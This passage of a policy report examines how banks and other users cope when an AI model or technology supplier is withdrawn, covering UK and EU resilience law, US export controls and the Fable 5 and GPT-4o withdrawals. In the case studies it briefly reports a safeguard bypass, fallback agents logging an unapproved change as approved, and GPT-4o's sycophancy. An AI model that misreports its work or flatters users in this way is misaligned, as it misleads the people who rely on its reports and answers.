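The note is less helpful on concentration. When a few suppliers dominate a market, a bank has little power to insist on the contract terms described above, and proprietary technology may make leaving a supplier slow and expensive. The FSB acknowledges that a bank cannot always leave at short notice without undue cost or risk. It advises banks to pay particular attention to digital services that are hard to replace, but this advice does not cover what to do when there is no replacement.

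### Written procedures and tests

The FSB suggests that banks write a "playbook" of the steps they would take once resolution begins. The PRA also accepts other documented and tested procedures. In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board's *Operational Guidance on Resolvability Testing for Banks* (2025) lists operational continuity as one of six areas for testing.

The Bank of England's first assessment of the major British banks was largely a review of documents, according to *Testing times require time for testing* (Smith, 2026), a speech by the official who has led this work since 2018. Smith now wants timed tests that cover the whole process and involve the people who would make the decisions. Such tests can show, for example, that a bank's data is poor or that its staff must assemble it by hand. The first assessment of medium-sized banks found weaknesses in their preparations for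 continuity. The Bank of England is now assessing the major banks with a focus on continuity and restructuring, and plans to publish its findings on 10 June 2027.

These arrangements have rarely been used in a real failure. By April 2026 the Bank of England had used its powers to transfer a failed bank or its business only twice, according to its *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026). It had never carried out a bail-in, which keeps a failed bank operating by making investors absorb its losses, partly by turning its debts into shares. When Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary failed in 2023, HSBC bought all of it, so nobody had to divide the business. Much of the British evidence therefore comes from assessments and exercises.

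### Impact tolerances

British regulators also use the impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption to an important service that a firm may plan to accept. They published their final rules on 31 March 2021, according to Forvis Mazars' *Operational resilience*. A firm sets a limit for each important service and arranges its systems and backups so it can restore the service within that time, even after a severe disruption.

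Resolution planning usually deals with a bank that has run out of money but whose computers still work. An impact tolerance, which limits how long a service can be disrupted, is mainly for operational failures at a bank that is still solvent. The limit is the same whatever the cause, so a bank that loses an AI model has as long to restore the service as it would after a flood in its data centre. An impact tolerance is therefore more useful for an AI withdrawal than a contract that protects the bank only during its own resolution.

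Suppose the imaginary bank decides that its business customers can be without payments for one working day. It can start a second data centre in four hours, well within the limit. Installing payment software from another supplier would take nine months, so the bank would need a stopgap, perhaps an arrangement to send urgent wage payments through another bank. The bank can use the limit to identify fallbacks that are too slow, but only if it sets the limit honestly and doesn't lengthen it to spend less on backups.

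The two sets of rules overlap when a service is important in normal times and also supports a critical function. The PRA expects a bank to keep such services resilient before, during and after resolution.

### One payment service through a resolution weekend

Suppose the imaginary bank is in Britain and has lost its capital on bad property loans, but its payment service works normally. The people and events below are invented, but the procedures follow the British guidance except where the SRB is named.

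The Bank of England aims to have three months to prepare for a resolution, though it may have much less. It looks for a buyer in secret and plans for a bridge institution in case it cannot find one. Bidders want to see the failing bank's supplier contracts and an overview of its IT systems. The imaginary bank can provide these within hours because it has kept its service catalogue up to date.

On Friday evening the authorities decide that the bank has met the conditions for resolution. The bank's staff go through the map and contact the providers. The software supplier asks about its next invoice, and the bank confirms that it has the money. The larger bank that connects it to the national payment system agrees to keep the connection open. Smith has said that banks offering this kind of access should keep serving clients in resolution as long as those clients meet their obligations.

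On Saturday the only bidder offers to buy the mortgages but not the payment business. The Bank of England generally prefers to sell a failed bank whole, partly because dividing it makes mistakes more likely. It turns down the offer and decides to move the deposits, payments and payment specialists to a bridge institution. The bad loans stay in the failed bank, and the data centre still belongs to the group's service company.

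Lawyers therefore draw up a transitional service agreement that lets the bridge institution use the data centre for 24 months, the SRB's example period. They can do this over a weekend because the existing agreement already specifies the service and its price. When Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009, the Bank of England made a similar arrangement that let the part left behind keep supplying services until the new owner had a permanent replacement.

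On Sunday, 37 of the 40 specialists accept a bonus to stay, and trained deputies take over from the other three. A lawyer notices that the parent's software licence does not mention a bridge institution. But the contract allows a transfer in resolution, so the supplier issues a new licence that afternoon. Engineers send several test payments, and on Monday morning the bank's 12,000 business customers can pay their staff and suppliers as usual.

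Without the transfer clause, the bridge institution would have had the data centre, the specialists and the money, but no right to run the software. If the supplier had taken until Wednesday to agree a new licence, the service would have exceeded its impact tolerance of one working day, although most customers could still have managed. If the supplier had taken two weeks, many of the 108,000 employees at firms with no other payment provider could have missed their wages.

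The bridge institution can normally operate for up to two years. The data centre agreement also lasts two years and starts on the same Monday. If the sale takes 22 months, the buyer will have only two months to move the payments to its own systems, unless the service company agrees to an extension.

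## What current law requires when a technology supplier or AI model is withdrawn

The contract terms that protect a failing bank do not help when a supplier leaves for its own reasons or a government orders it to stop. Two separate bodies of law cover those cases. Financial regulation in Britain and the EU requires financial firms, and some of their suppliers, to prepare for the loss of a service. Laws on AI and exports let governments stop a model but contain very little about the people using it.

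### How Britain designates a critical supplier

A critical third party is a supplier that financial authorities oversee because its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Parliament created the British regime in 2023 by amending the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, can designate a supplier as critical only if it believes that failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in that system. It must consider how important the services are to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and the number and type of financial firms that use them.

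This test is close to the Financial Stability Board's impact assessment for critical functions, but the Act does not list substitutability among the factors. The Act also protects the wider economy only indirectly. The Treasury could not designate a supplier whose loss would halt thousands of factories but not affect the financial system.

The Treasury normally designates a supplier on the recommendation of the Bank of England, its supervisory arm the PRA, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for a decision, usually including three months for the supplier to make its case. Parliament does not debate or vote on the decision. The designation covers the whole company, but the regulators oversee only its systemic services, those whose disruption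 could cause the wider harm.

The first four critical third party designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three companies that supply payment and trading technology (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

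None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, and cloud companies sell access to models from other developers. But the rules cover a model sold by a designated company only if it is part of a systemic service.

### What a designated supplier must do

The regulators' rules apply as soon as a designation takes effect. A joint statement by the Bank of England (2024), the PRA and the FCA explains eight requirements for keeping systemic services running. Among other things, a designated supplier must manage risks from its own suppliers, defend itself against cyberattacks and test changes before making them. It must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each systemic service, much like a bank's impact tolerance, and tell its financial customers that level.

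A supplier has three months to send the regulators a first self-assessment and 12 months to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each systemic service. The regulators list AI models among the things a map may include, which gives them an indirect view of AI developers. If a designated cloud company needs another firm's model to deliver a systemic service, it must take reasonable steps to make sure that firm cooperates and gives the regulators relevant information. This rule binds only the cloud company, so a developer that refused to cooperate would not be breaking it.

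The last of the eight requirements, the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, is the most relevant to a withdrawal. A supplier must have measures ready for the termination of any systemic service "for any reason". These include arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way, transfer it to someone else where applicable, and return customers' data and other assets. The joint statement's examples of reasons include takeovers, insolvency, and legal, political and regulatory issues such as sanctions and enforcement action. A government order to withdraw an AI model would seem to qualify.

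Under this requirement, the supplier must write termination plans, share them with the firms that use the service, and give those firms reasonable support for "an appropriate transitional period", but the regulators have not said how long that is. The supplier does not have to keep the service going or hand over more of its intellectual property than an orderly transition needs.

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples uses an AI model to check payments for fraud, and the Treasury has designated the model's developer. One evening a government orders the developer to end all access by midnight. The bank should already have read the developer's termination plan. It should get its data back in a usable form and some help setting up a replacement. It would probably not get the model, even if the developer had trained a version on the bank's own records. If the bank has no other way to check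 payments the next morning, it will have to delay them or send them unchecked.

It is also unclear when the loss of one model counts as the termination of a service. A developer might withdraw its newest model and offer customers an older one through the same connection. The regulators could treat this as a change to the service. The developer should then assess and test the change beforehand and tell customers about the likely effects, but it would have little time to do so if it withdrew the model overnight for safety reasons.

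The regulators can also direct a designated supplier to do something or stop doing it, with immediate effect if necessary. A supplier that follows a direction in good faith is immune from claims for damages if the direction is meant to reduce a threat to the financial system. In principle, the regulators could direct a designated developer to keep a model available to banks for another week, but a British direction would not free an American developer from a US government order.

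### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025 and relies more on contracts between financial firms and their suppliers. Article 28 requires firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a "critical or important function". This category is broader than the critical functions in resolution planning because it includes activities whose disruption would seriously harm only the firm. The firm must identify alternatives, test its exit plan, and be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients.

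Under Article 30, contracts for these services must include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves elsewhere. This is stronger than the British duty of reasonable support. It also applies whether or not anyone has designated the supplier, so an AI developer that sells a model directly to an EU bank for important work should already have agreed to it. If the bank buys the model through a cloud host, the clause binds the host. Either way, the transition period offers little protection if a government has forbidden the developer to serve the bank, because a contract cannot make a company break the law.

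DORA also has a list of critical suppliers, chosen partly by how hard they would be to replace. EU supervisors named 19 companies in November 2025, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. None was a specialist AI developer. The supervisors planned to examine whether the companies' risk management and governance would keep their services resilient, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among 'Critical' Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025). The list still had 19 companies when Britain designated its first critical suppliers, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

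Some risk managers doubt how much control this gives the EU over US suppliers, according to *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026). They were mainly worried about cloud companies, but their concern applies at least as much to AI models. If the parent company or the US government decides to withdraw a model, a European subsidiary can have an excellent termination plan and still learn of the decision at the same time as its customers.

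### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

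The Act uses "withdraw" in a narrower sense than usual. It defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as taking a product back or disabling it for existing users, though these definitions were written for AI systems rather than models. Withdrawal and recall would probably have the same effect for a model that runs on the developer's computers. The Commission could end official distribution of an open-weight model, but a recall would be very hard to carry out because people would still have their copies.

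The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue and can accept binding commitments from the developer instead of going further. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but can skip this step in an emergency. The developer's customers have no such right, and Article 93 does not require the Commission to warn them, give them time to move or assess what would happen to their work.

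The article limits the Commission to measures that are "necessary and appropriate", and EU law has a general principle that official action must be proportionate. The Commission would therefore have good reason to consider the effect on users, but an insurer or a hospital could not use either rule to claim a fixed number of days.

### US export controls and the bills before Congress

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress designed for a different purpose, to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for every customer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

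Under US export controls, giving a foreign national in the United States access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", as if the company had sent the technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig warned that this could also apply to indirect use. A company might therefore have to check who uses an office tool that sends requests to the model in the background, and whether the tool would keep sending them after a suspension.

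A lawyer at Baker McKenzie, who had not seen the order, expected it to rest partly on the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's main export rules. Congress exempted decisions under the statute behind those rules, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, from the usual federal requirements for public notice and comment, and closed the usual route for challenging those decisions in court. The statute's policy section calls for controls only after "full consideration" of their impact on the US economy. This gives officials a reason to consider American users in general, but it does not entitle those users to a warning. The section does not mention the economies of other countries, and a British bank that lost access would have to rely on its own preparations.

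Members of Congress have proposed more specific powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, compares three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Refusing approval would disrupt few people's work, because hardly anyone depends on an unreleased model. Notice and transition periods would matter if the government blocked a model already in use, and Congress can still change what the bills say about them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, which would give companies time to prepare for the law, though not necessarily for a particular order.

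The powers already in force treat users very differently. The two financial ones in this table apply only to designated suppliers.

| Power | Who can use it | Notice to the supplier | Time for users to move | Duty to consider users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on serving financial firms | Financial regulators | A warning notice first | None specified | The ban must not threaten financial stability |
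| DORA suspension of a service | National financial authorities | 60 days to answer earlier recommendations | Required | Authorities must consider financial firms' continuity |
| AI Act restriction, withdrawal or recall | European Commission | Normally ten working days to respond | None specified | No specific duty |
| US export-control order | Commerce Department | None required | None required | A general policy on the US economy |

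DORA shows that a law can let authorities stop a service while giving its users time to prepare. Authorities can use its suspension power only as a last resort, and they must give financial firms long enough to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans. This delay works for a supplier with weak risk management, since a few more weeks of service will usually do little harm, but it would be a poor fit for a model that was helping attackers every day.

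### Users outside the continuity rules

Whether a user has any protection depends mostly on its industry and where it operates.

| User | Must it plan for losing the model? | Must the developer help it move? |
|---|---|---|
| UK bank, for an important service | Yes | Only if the Treasury has designated the developer, or if the contract requires it |
| EU bank, for a critical or important function | Yes, with a tested exit plan | Yes, through the contract, if it buys directly |
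| Larger hospital or energy company in the EU | Yes, as part of general continuity planning | Only if the contract requires it |
| Small manufacturer, charity or self-employed translator | Usually not | Only if the contract requires it |
| Consumer | No | Only if the contract or consumer law requires it |

The FCA states that British financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency planning, even when they rely on designated suppliers. Linklaters notes that firms will also have to report more about their suppliers from 2027. TLT's *PRA, BoE and FCA material third party reporting requirements* includes AI tools among the arrangements these rules cover, even where a firm is not outsourcing work it would otherwise do itself. The reports should help regulators see how many firms depend on the same developer, at least where firms know which model is in the products they buy.

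Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires many medium-sized and large organisations in essential industries to plan for business continuity and manage risks from suppliers. A hospital may therefore have to prepare for the loss of a model, but the directive does not require the developer to give the hospital a transition period. The EU's Data Act is closer to what a smaller business would need. It gives cloud customers a right to continued service while they switch providers, but that right begins when the customer decides to leave.

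Small firms and individuals outside these industries generally have only their contracts to rely on. These may require notice before a routine retirement, but they often let the supplier suspend access at once for legal or security reasons. A translation business that used one model for all its work could close because of a withdrawal, and no authority would have had a duty to consider the effect on that business.

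### Whether to designate AI developers

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and financial regulators, recommended designating "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year. The Treasury has acted on the cloud part of this recommendation. Computer Weekly reported that in April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" over the regime. In the Bank of England's reply to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, deputy governor Breeden (2026) confirmed that an AI provider could be designated if its failure would threaten financial stability. Breeden said the evidence suggested that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could grow rapidly.

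Evidence since then partly supports the committee. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems. But the figure does not show how many of those systems would stop without that AI, or how many depend on the same developer, and the Treasury would need to know both. "AI" can also mean an older prediction tool that has little in common with a frontier model.

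Timing is a better argument for acting early. If a recommendation takes six months to process and the supplier then has 12 months to finish mapping what its service depends on, regulators may wait 18 months for the full map. For a recommendation made in December 2026, that would be about June 2028. Dependence on an AI model can grow much faster than that, so a Treasury that waited for clear proof of systemic risk would probably act too late.

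Designation would also give banks a termination plan, which they would struggle to negotiate individually. A developer with thousands of customers has little reason to write a plan for one of them, but under Requirement 8 it would have to write one and share it with every financial firm that used the systemic service. The cloud designations are not a substitute, because a cloud host cannot offer a model that its developer has withdrawn.

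The first objection to designating an AI developer is that the Treasury cannot designate a company just because its technology is famous or might become essential later. Compliance and oversight also cost money, and the regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The rules may also suit a payment network better than a developer that replaces its models several times a year. If the developer had to test every change for its effect on banks, it might take longer to fix a dangerous fault.

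Some customers might also treat designation as a promise that the service will survive. The FCA says designation is not the same as authorisation, and the Financial Stability Board gave a similar warning about critical functions. If banks relied more heavily on a model because its developer was designated, withdrawing it would do more harm.

The most serious objection to designation is that it could protect a dangerous model from being withdrawn. Designation amounts to an official finding that disrupting the developer's services could threaten the financial system, and the developer could cite that finding to any authority that wanted the model withdrawn. British law already gives the developer's argument some weight. Regulators can ban a designated supplier from serving financial firms when it breaks the rules, but only if they are satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability.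 The ban would therefore be hardest to use against the suppliers on which finance depends most.

However, that condition applies only to this penalty. It does not bind the European Commission or the US Commerce Department, or stop a developer from withdrawing its own model. The regulators can limit a ban to certain services or customers, so they might be able to block new contracts while existing customers move. Heavy dependence would make officials hesitate even if nobody had designated the developer.

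A working termination plan would make a withdrawal less harmful and therefore easier to order. Designating a developer that meets the legal test seems more likely to help with a withdrawal than to prevent one, as long as regulators check that banks could manage without the model. The Treasury could reduce the remaining risk by stating in each designation of an AI developer that the purpose is to protect financial services and that the designation is no reason to keep an unsafe model running.

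## What happened when AI models in use were withdrawn

The US export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours. This is the best-documented withdrawal of a model in public use, but the models were only three days old. The withdrawals of OpenAI's GPT-4o and of Anthropic's products at the US Defense Department affected people who had relied on those systems for much longer.

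### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

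By Thursday, researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with the White House about something else and spoke to the Treasury secretary the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

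At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not comply. At 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply just before 9.58 p.m. and an error message at 9.59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). The message told users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model.

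Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar from using them. It said it did so because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking customers' locations would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

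David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side that weekend. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Amodei refused and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks.

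Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without safeguards, so the government had reason to take a bypass seriously. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The order was therefore partly a way to gain time. Officials did not extend it to other companies' models because they thought none had reached the same level.

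Officials also had doubts about Anthropic. One complained of its "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 Mythos users. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also feared a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though Semafor could not establish how the government knew. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their conversations.

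Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the bypass narrow. It said the flaws the model had found were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. Anthropic argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that if the government recalled every model over a finding like this, nearly all new releases would stop. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

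Anthropic later tested eight other models and said that all of them could match the most advanced result in Amazon's report. The company had a strong interest in the outcome of these tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic had supplied and also thought the government had overreacted. The government has not published its own evidence.

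If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the order withdrew a useful model for little gain in security. But officials had to decide before anyone had tested the claim thoroughly. When researchers find a small flaw two days after a launch, it is reasonable to worry that others will find a larger one. That worry would justify a short pause more easily than a suspension of almost three weeks.

Several of the main facts have sources other than Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which Bloomberg later published. Lutnick announced the approval of Fable 5's return. Accounts of the 90-minute deadline, the difficulty of checking nationality and the seriousness of the bypass come mainly from Anthropic or people close to it. The two sides also disagree about the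 warning Anthropic received. An official described hours of talks early on Friday, while the source at Anthropic said the company first heard of a national security threat at 1 p.m.

The order's legal basis is uncertain too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful, according to the essay, that answering someone's question over the internet counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives its parameters.

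### How access returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the first talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The approval covered these organisations' foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer had to check each person's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, which made it risky to build anything important on the restored model.

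The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 19 days after the cut-off. Some accounts wrongly say it returned on 18 June, but Herrera and Nolan reported that evening that both models were still offline. The error may come from reports such as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, which said on 30 June that Anthropic had pulled the model 18 days earlier. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government for cutting off* also wrongly describes Fable 5 as already back, with nationality checks, when a customer sued on 23 June over its absence.

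Customers got Fable 5 back at different times. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised to restore access on 1 July for users of the company's own services. Those who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there, which the company said it would do as quickly as possible.

Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers, to recognise the method in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases. It also says that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

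The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many. At launch, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026), so Anthropic was already sending some work to an Opus model in up to 5% of sessions. The stricter filter has presumably raised that share. A programmer who chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do a job may still be unable to do parts of it.

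### What named users lost

Few users have described under their own names how the suspension affected them, and none has publicly reported a financial loss. The most detailed account comes from Gene Kim, who writes books on running software reliably, in an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

Gene Kim had built a personal system that searches thousands of his old screenshots, videos and recorded meetings. It had about 50,000 lines of code and was run by several AI agents, with Fable 5 making the most important decisions. When the order came, he already expected to lose the model about ten days later, apparently because Anthropic had included it in some subscriptions only until 22 June. He had spent about a day testing whether Opus 4.8 could replace it.

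Gene Kim's agents switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task, and most of the resulting faults were hard to recognize. One agent kept signing its log entries as Fable. Another entry listed a change as approved when nobody had approved it. The system's status page stayed green throughout. Kim described this as "a normal state quietly going wrong". He turned off a dozen automatic timers, but another scheduled job still ran at three in the morning.

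Much of the trouble came from a small difference in how the models handled an out-of-date help page. The page was for the system's main tool and did not list some of the tool's commands. Fable 5 would treat the page as probably wrong, read the underlying code and run the command anyway, whereas Opus 4.8 would rely on the page and stop.

Gene Kim restored the system in about three hours, mainly because he found unfinished instructions that Fable 5 had written before the cut-off, which new Opus 4.8 sessions could use to run the system. He later tried a competing OpenAI product and found that switching took almost no effort. This is one expert's description of a hobby project, and nobody else depended on the result, but it shows that an automatic fallback can hide a failure. A hospital or bank in the same position might have preferred a plain error message, since staff would at least have known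 they needed to step in.

Other named users lost less, or described their losses less precisely. Cheong and Applegate's *UK founder loses access to Anthropic's Fable 5 mid-project after US government* reports that Sean McDonnell, a British business owner, lost the model in the middle of a project but had a backup plan. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while evaluating them. This interrupted safety research, though it is unclear how much work the institute had to repeat or delay.

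The strongest claim of harm comes from Legion, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (The Star, 2026) quotes the company's legal complaint, which called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion said the order had left its engineers idle and that competitors would gain ground it could never recover.

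These are allegations, and reports of the lawsuit give no figures for lost sales or delayed work. A company that asks a court to suspend an order while a case continues normally has to show irreparable harm, so Legion had a legal reason to describe its losses as irreparable. Its engineers could still have used Opus 4.8, which was available before Fable 5 launched. Fable 5 was unavailable to Legion's rivals too, though Legion may still have fallen behind any that kept a better tool.

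Some organisations avoided the worst effects of the withdrawal because they had an older version. Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, a security company, kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but now learned that it would not get access. It had been counting on the tool but had not yet made it part of its work.

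Reports about unnamed users are harder to assess. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that automated work stopped partway through and that companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals had been using Fable 5. Nolan's account of this remark does not specify how many hospitals used it, what they used it for, or whether patient care suffered.

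### Predictions and advice from consultants

Much of what consultants, lawyers and security companies wrote about the suspension was advice or prediction. Greenberg Traurig warned that firms that had already connected Fable 5 to their systems "may experience service interruption", but it did not identify any firm that had experienced one.

In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, the consultancy Gartner judged that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. But it also saw a longer-term risk, and advised companies to decide for themselves which tasks should move to another model rather than rely on a supplier's automatic choice. Gene Kim's experience supports that advice. Gartner added that some tasks might have to go back to people if no other model was good enough.

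IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* quotes executives at two security companies who recommend planning ahead and making models easy to replace. One of them said many more organisations were now making such plans. This is plausible, but security companies can gain customers when others worry about disruption. The article does not measure any losses.

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage customer relationships, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list such risks so that investors cannot later claim they were not warned. The warning does not show how much money Anthropic lost because of the June suspension.

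### Why a three-day-old model is a weak test

Organisations come to depend on a model gradually. They try it, use it for a few tasks, connect it to other software and train staff to work with it. Later they may stop maintaining the older method or move the people who knew it to other jobs. Hardly any large organisation could have done all this between Tuesday and Friday, and a careful hospital or bank would probably still have been reviewing the contract.

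Users could also easily switch to Opus 4.8, which was still running and which many of them had presumably been using the week before. Under the banking test, Fable 5 was easy to replace for most purposes, so its withdrawal would probably not have stopped a critical function even if a bank had adopted it on the first day. The suspension is weak evidence of what would happen if users lost a model after two years of use, especially if the developer's other models disappeared with it.

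Gene Kim's case is a partial exception because part of his system came to depend on Fable 5 within days. He was working alone and could change whatever he liked. AI agents write software quickly, and one model can produce tools that another cannot easily use. Small companies may therefore become dependent on a model much faster than large organisations with formal approval procedures.

The order did provide a good test of how much warning users might get. It showed that a government could make a developer withdraw a leading model in an evening, and that the developer might be unable to keep the model available to users the order did not cover. Neither result depends on how long people had used the model.

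### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without advance notice, made it the replacement for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year. OpenAI wanted one system to choose the right model for each question, so it removed the menu that let users pick older models. The part of GPT-5 that chose between models failed for some of the first day, which OpenAI said had made GPT-5 seem less capable.

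Many users objected, and some described losing a companion. Others said GPT-5 gave shorter or colder answers, or did not suit their habits. OpenAI announced within about a day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and it was in their menus again by the middle of the month. People with free accounts did not get it back. Businesses that connected their own software to GPT-4o never lost it, because OpenAI had removed it only from ChatGPT.

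OpenAI had promised plenty of notice if it ever retired GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was still hundreds of thousands of people. Those who had stayed with GPT-4o were probably the users who valued it most.

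The campaign to keep GPT-4o is good evidence that users were unhappy, but it does not show how many people were harmed, because satisfied users had no reason to join. Nobody has reliably estimated how much working time users lost. GPT-5 was an adequate substitute for most office tasks, but users who wanted GPT-4o's particular manner could not get it from a more capable model.

The quick reversal also shows that users can delay a withdrawal. From August 2025, families brought lawsuits that blamed suicides on GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users, although OpenAI denied responsibility. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August for reasons other than safety, but bringing it back meant that the behaviour that worried the families stayed in use for another six months.

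### The Defense Department's move away from Anthropic

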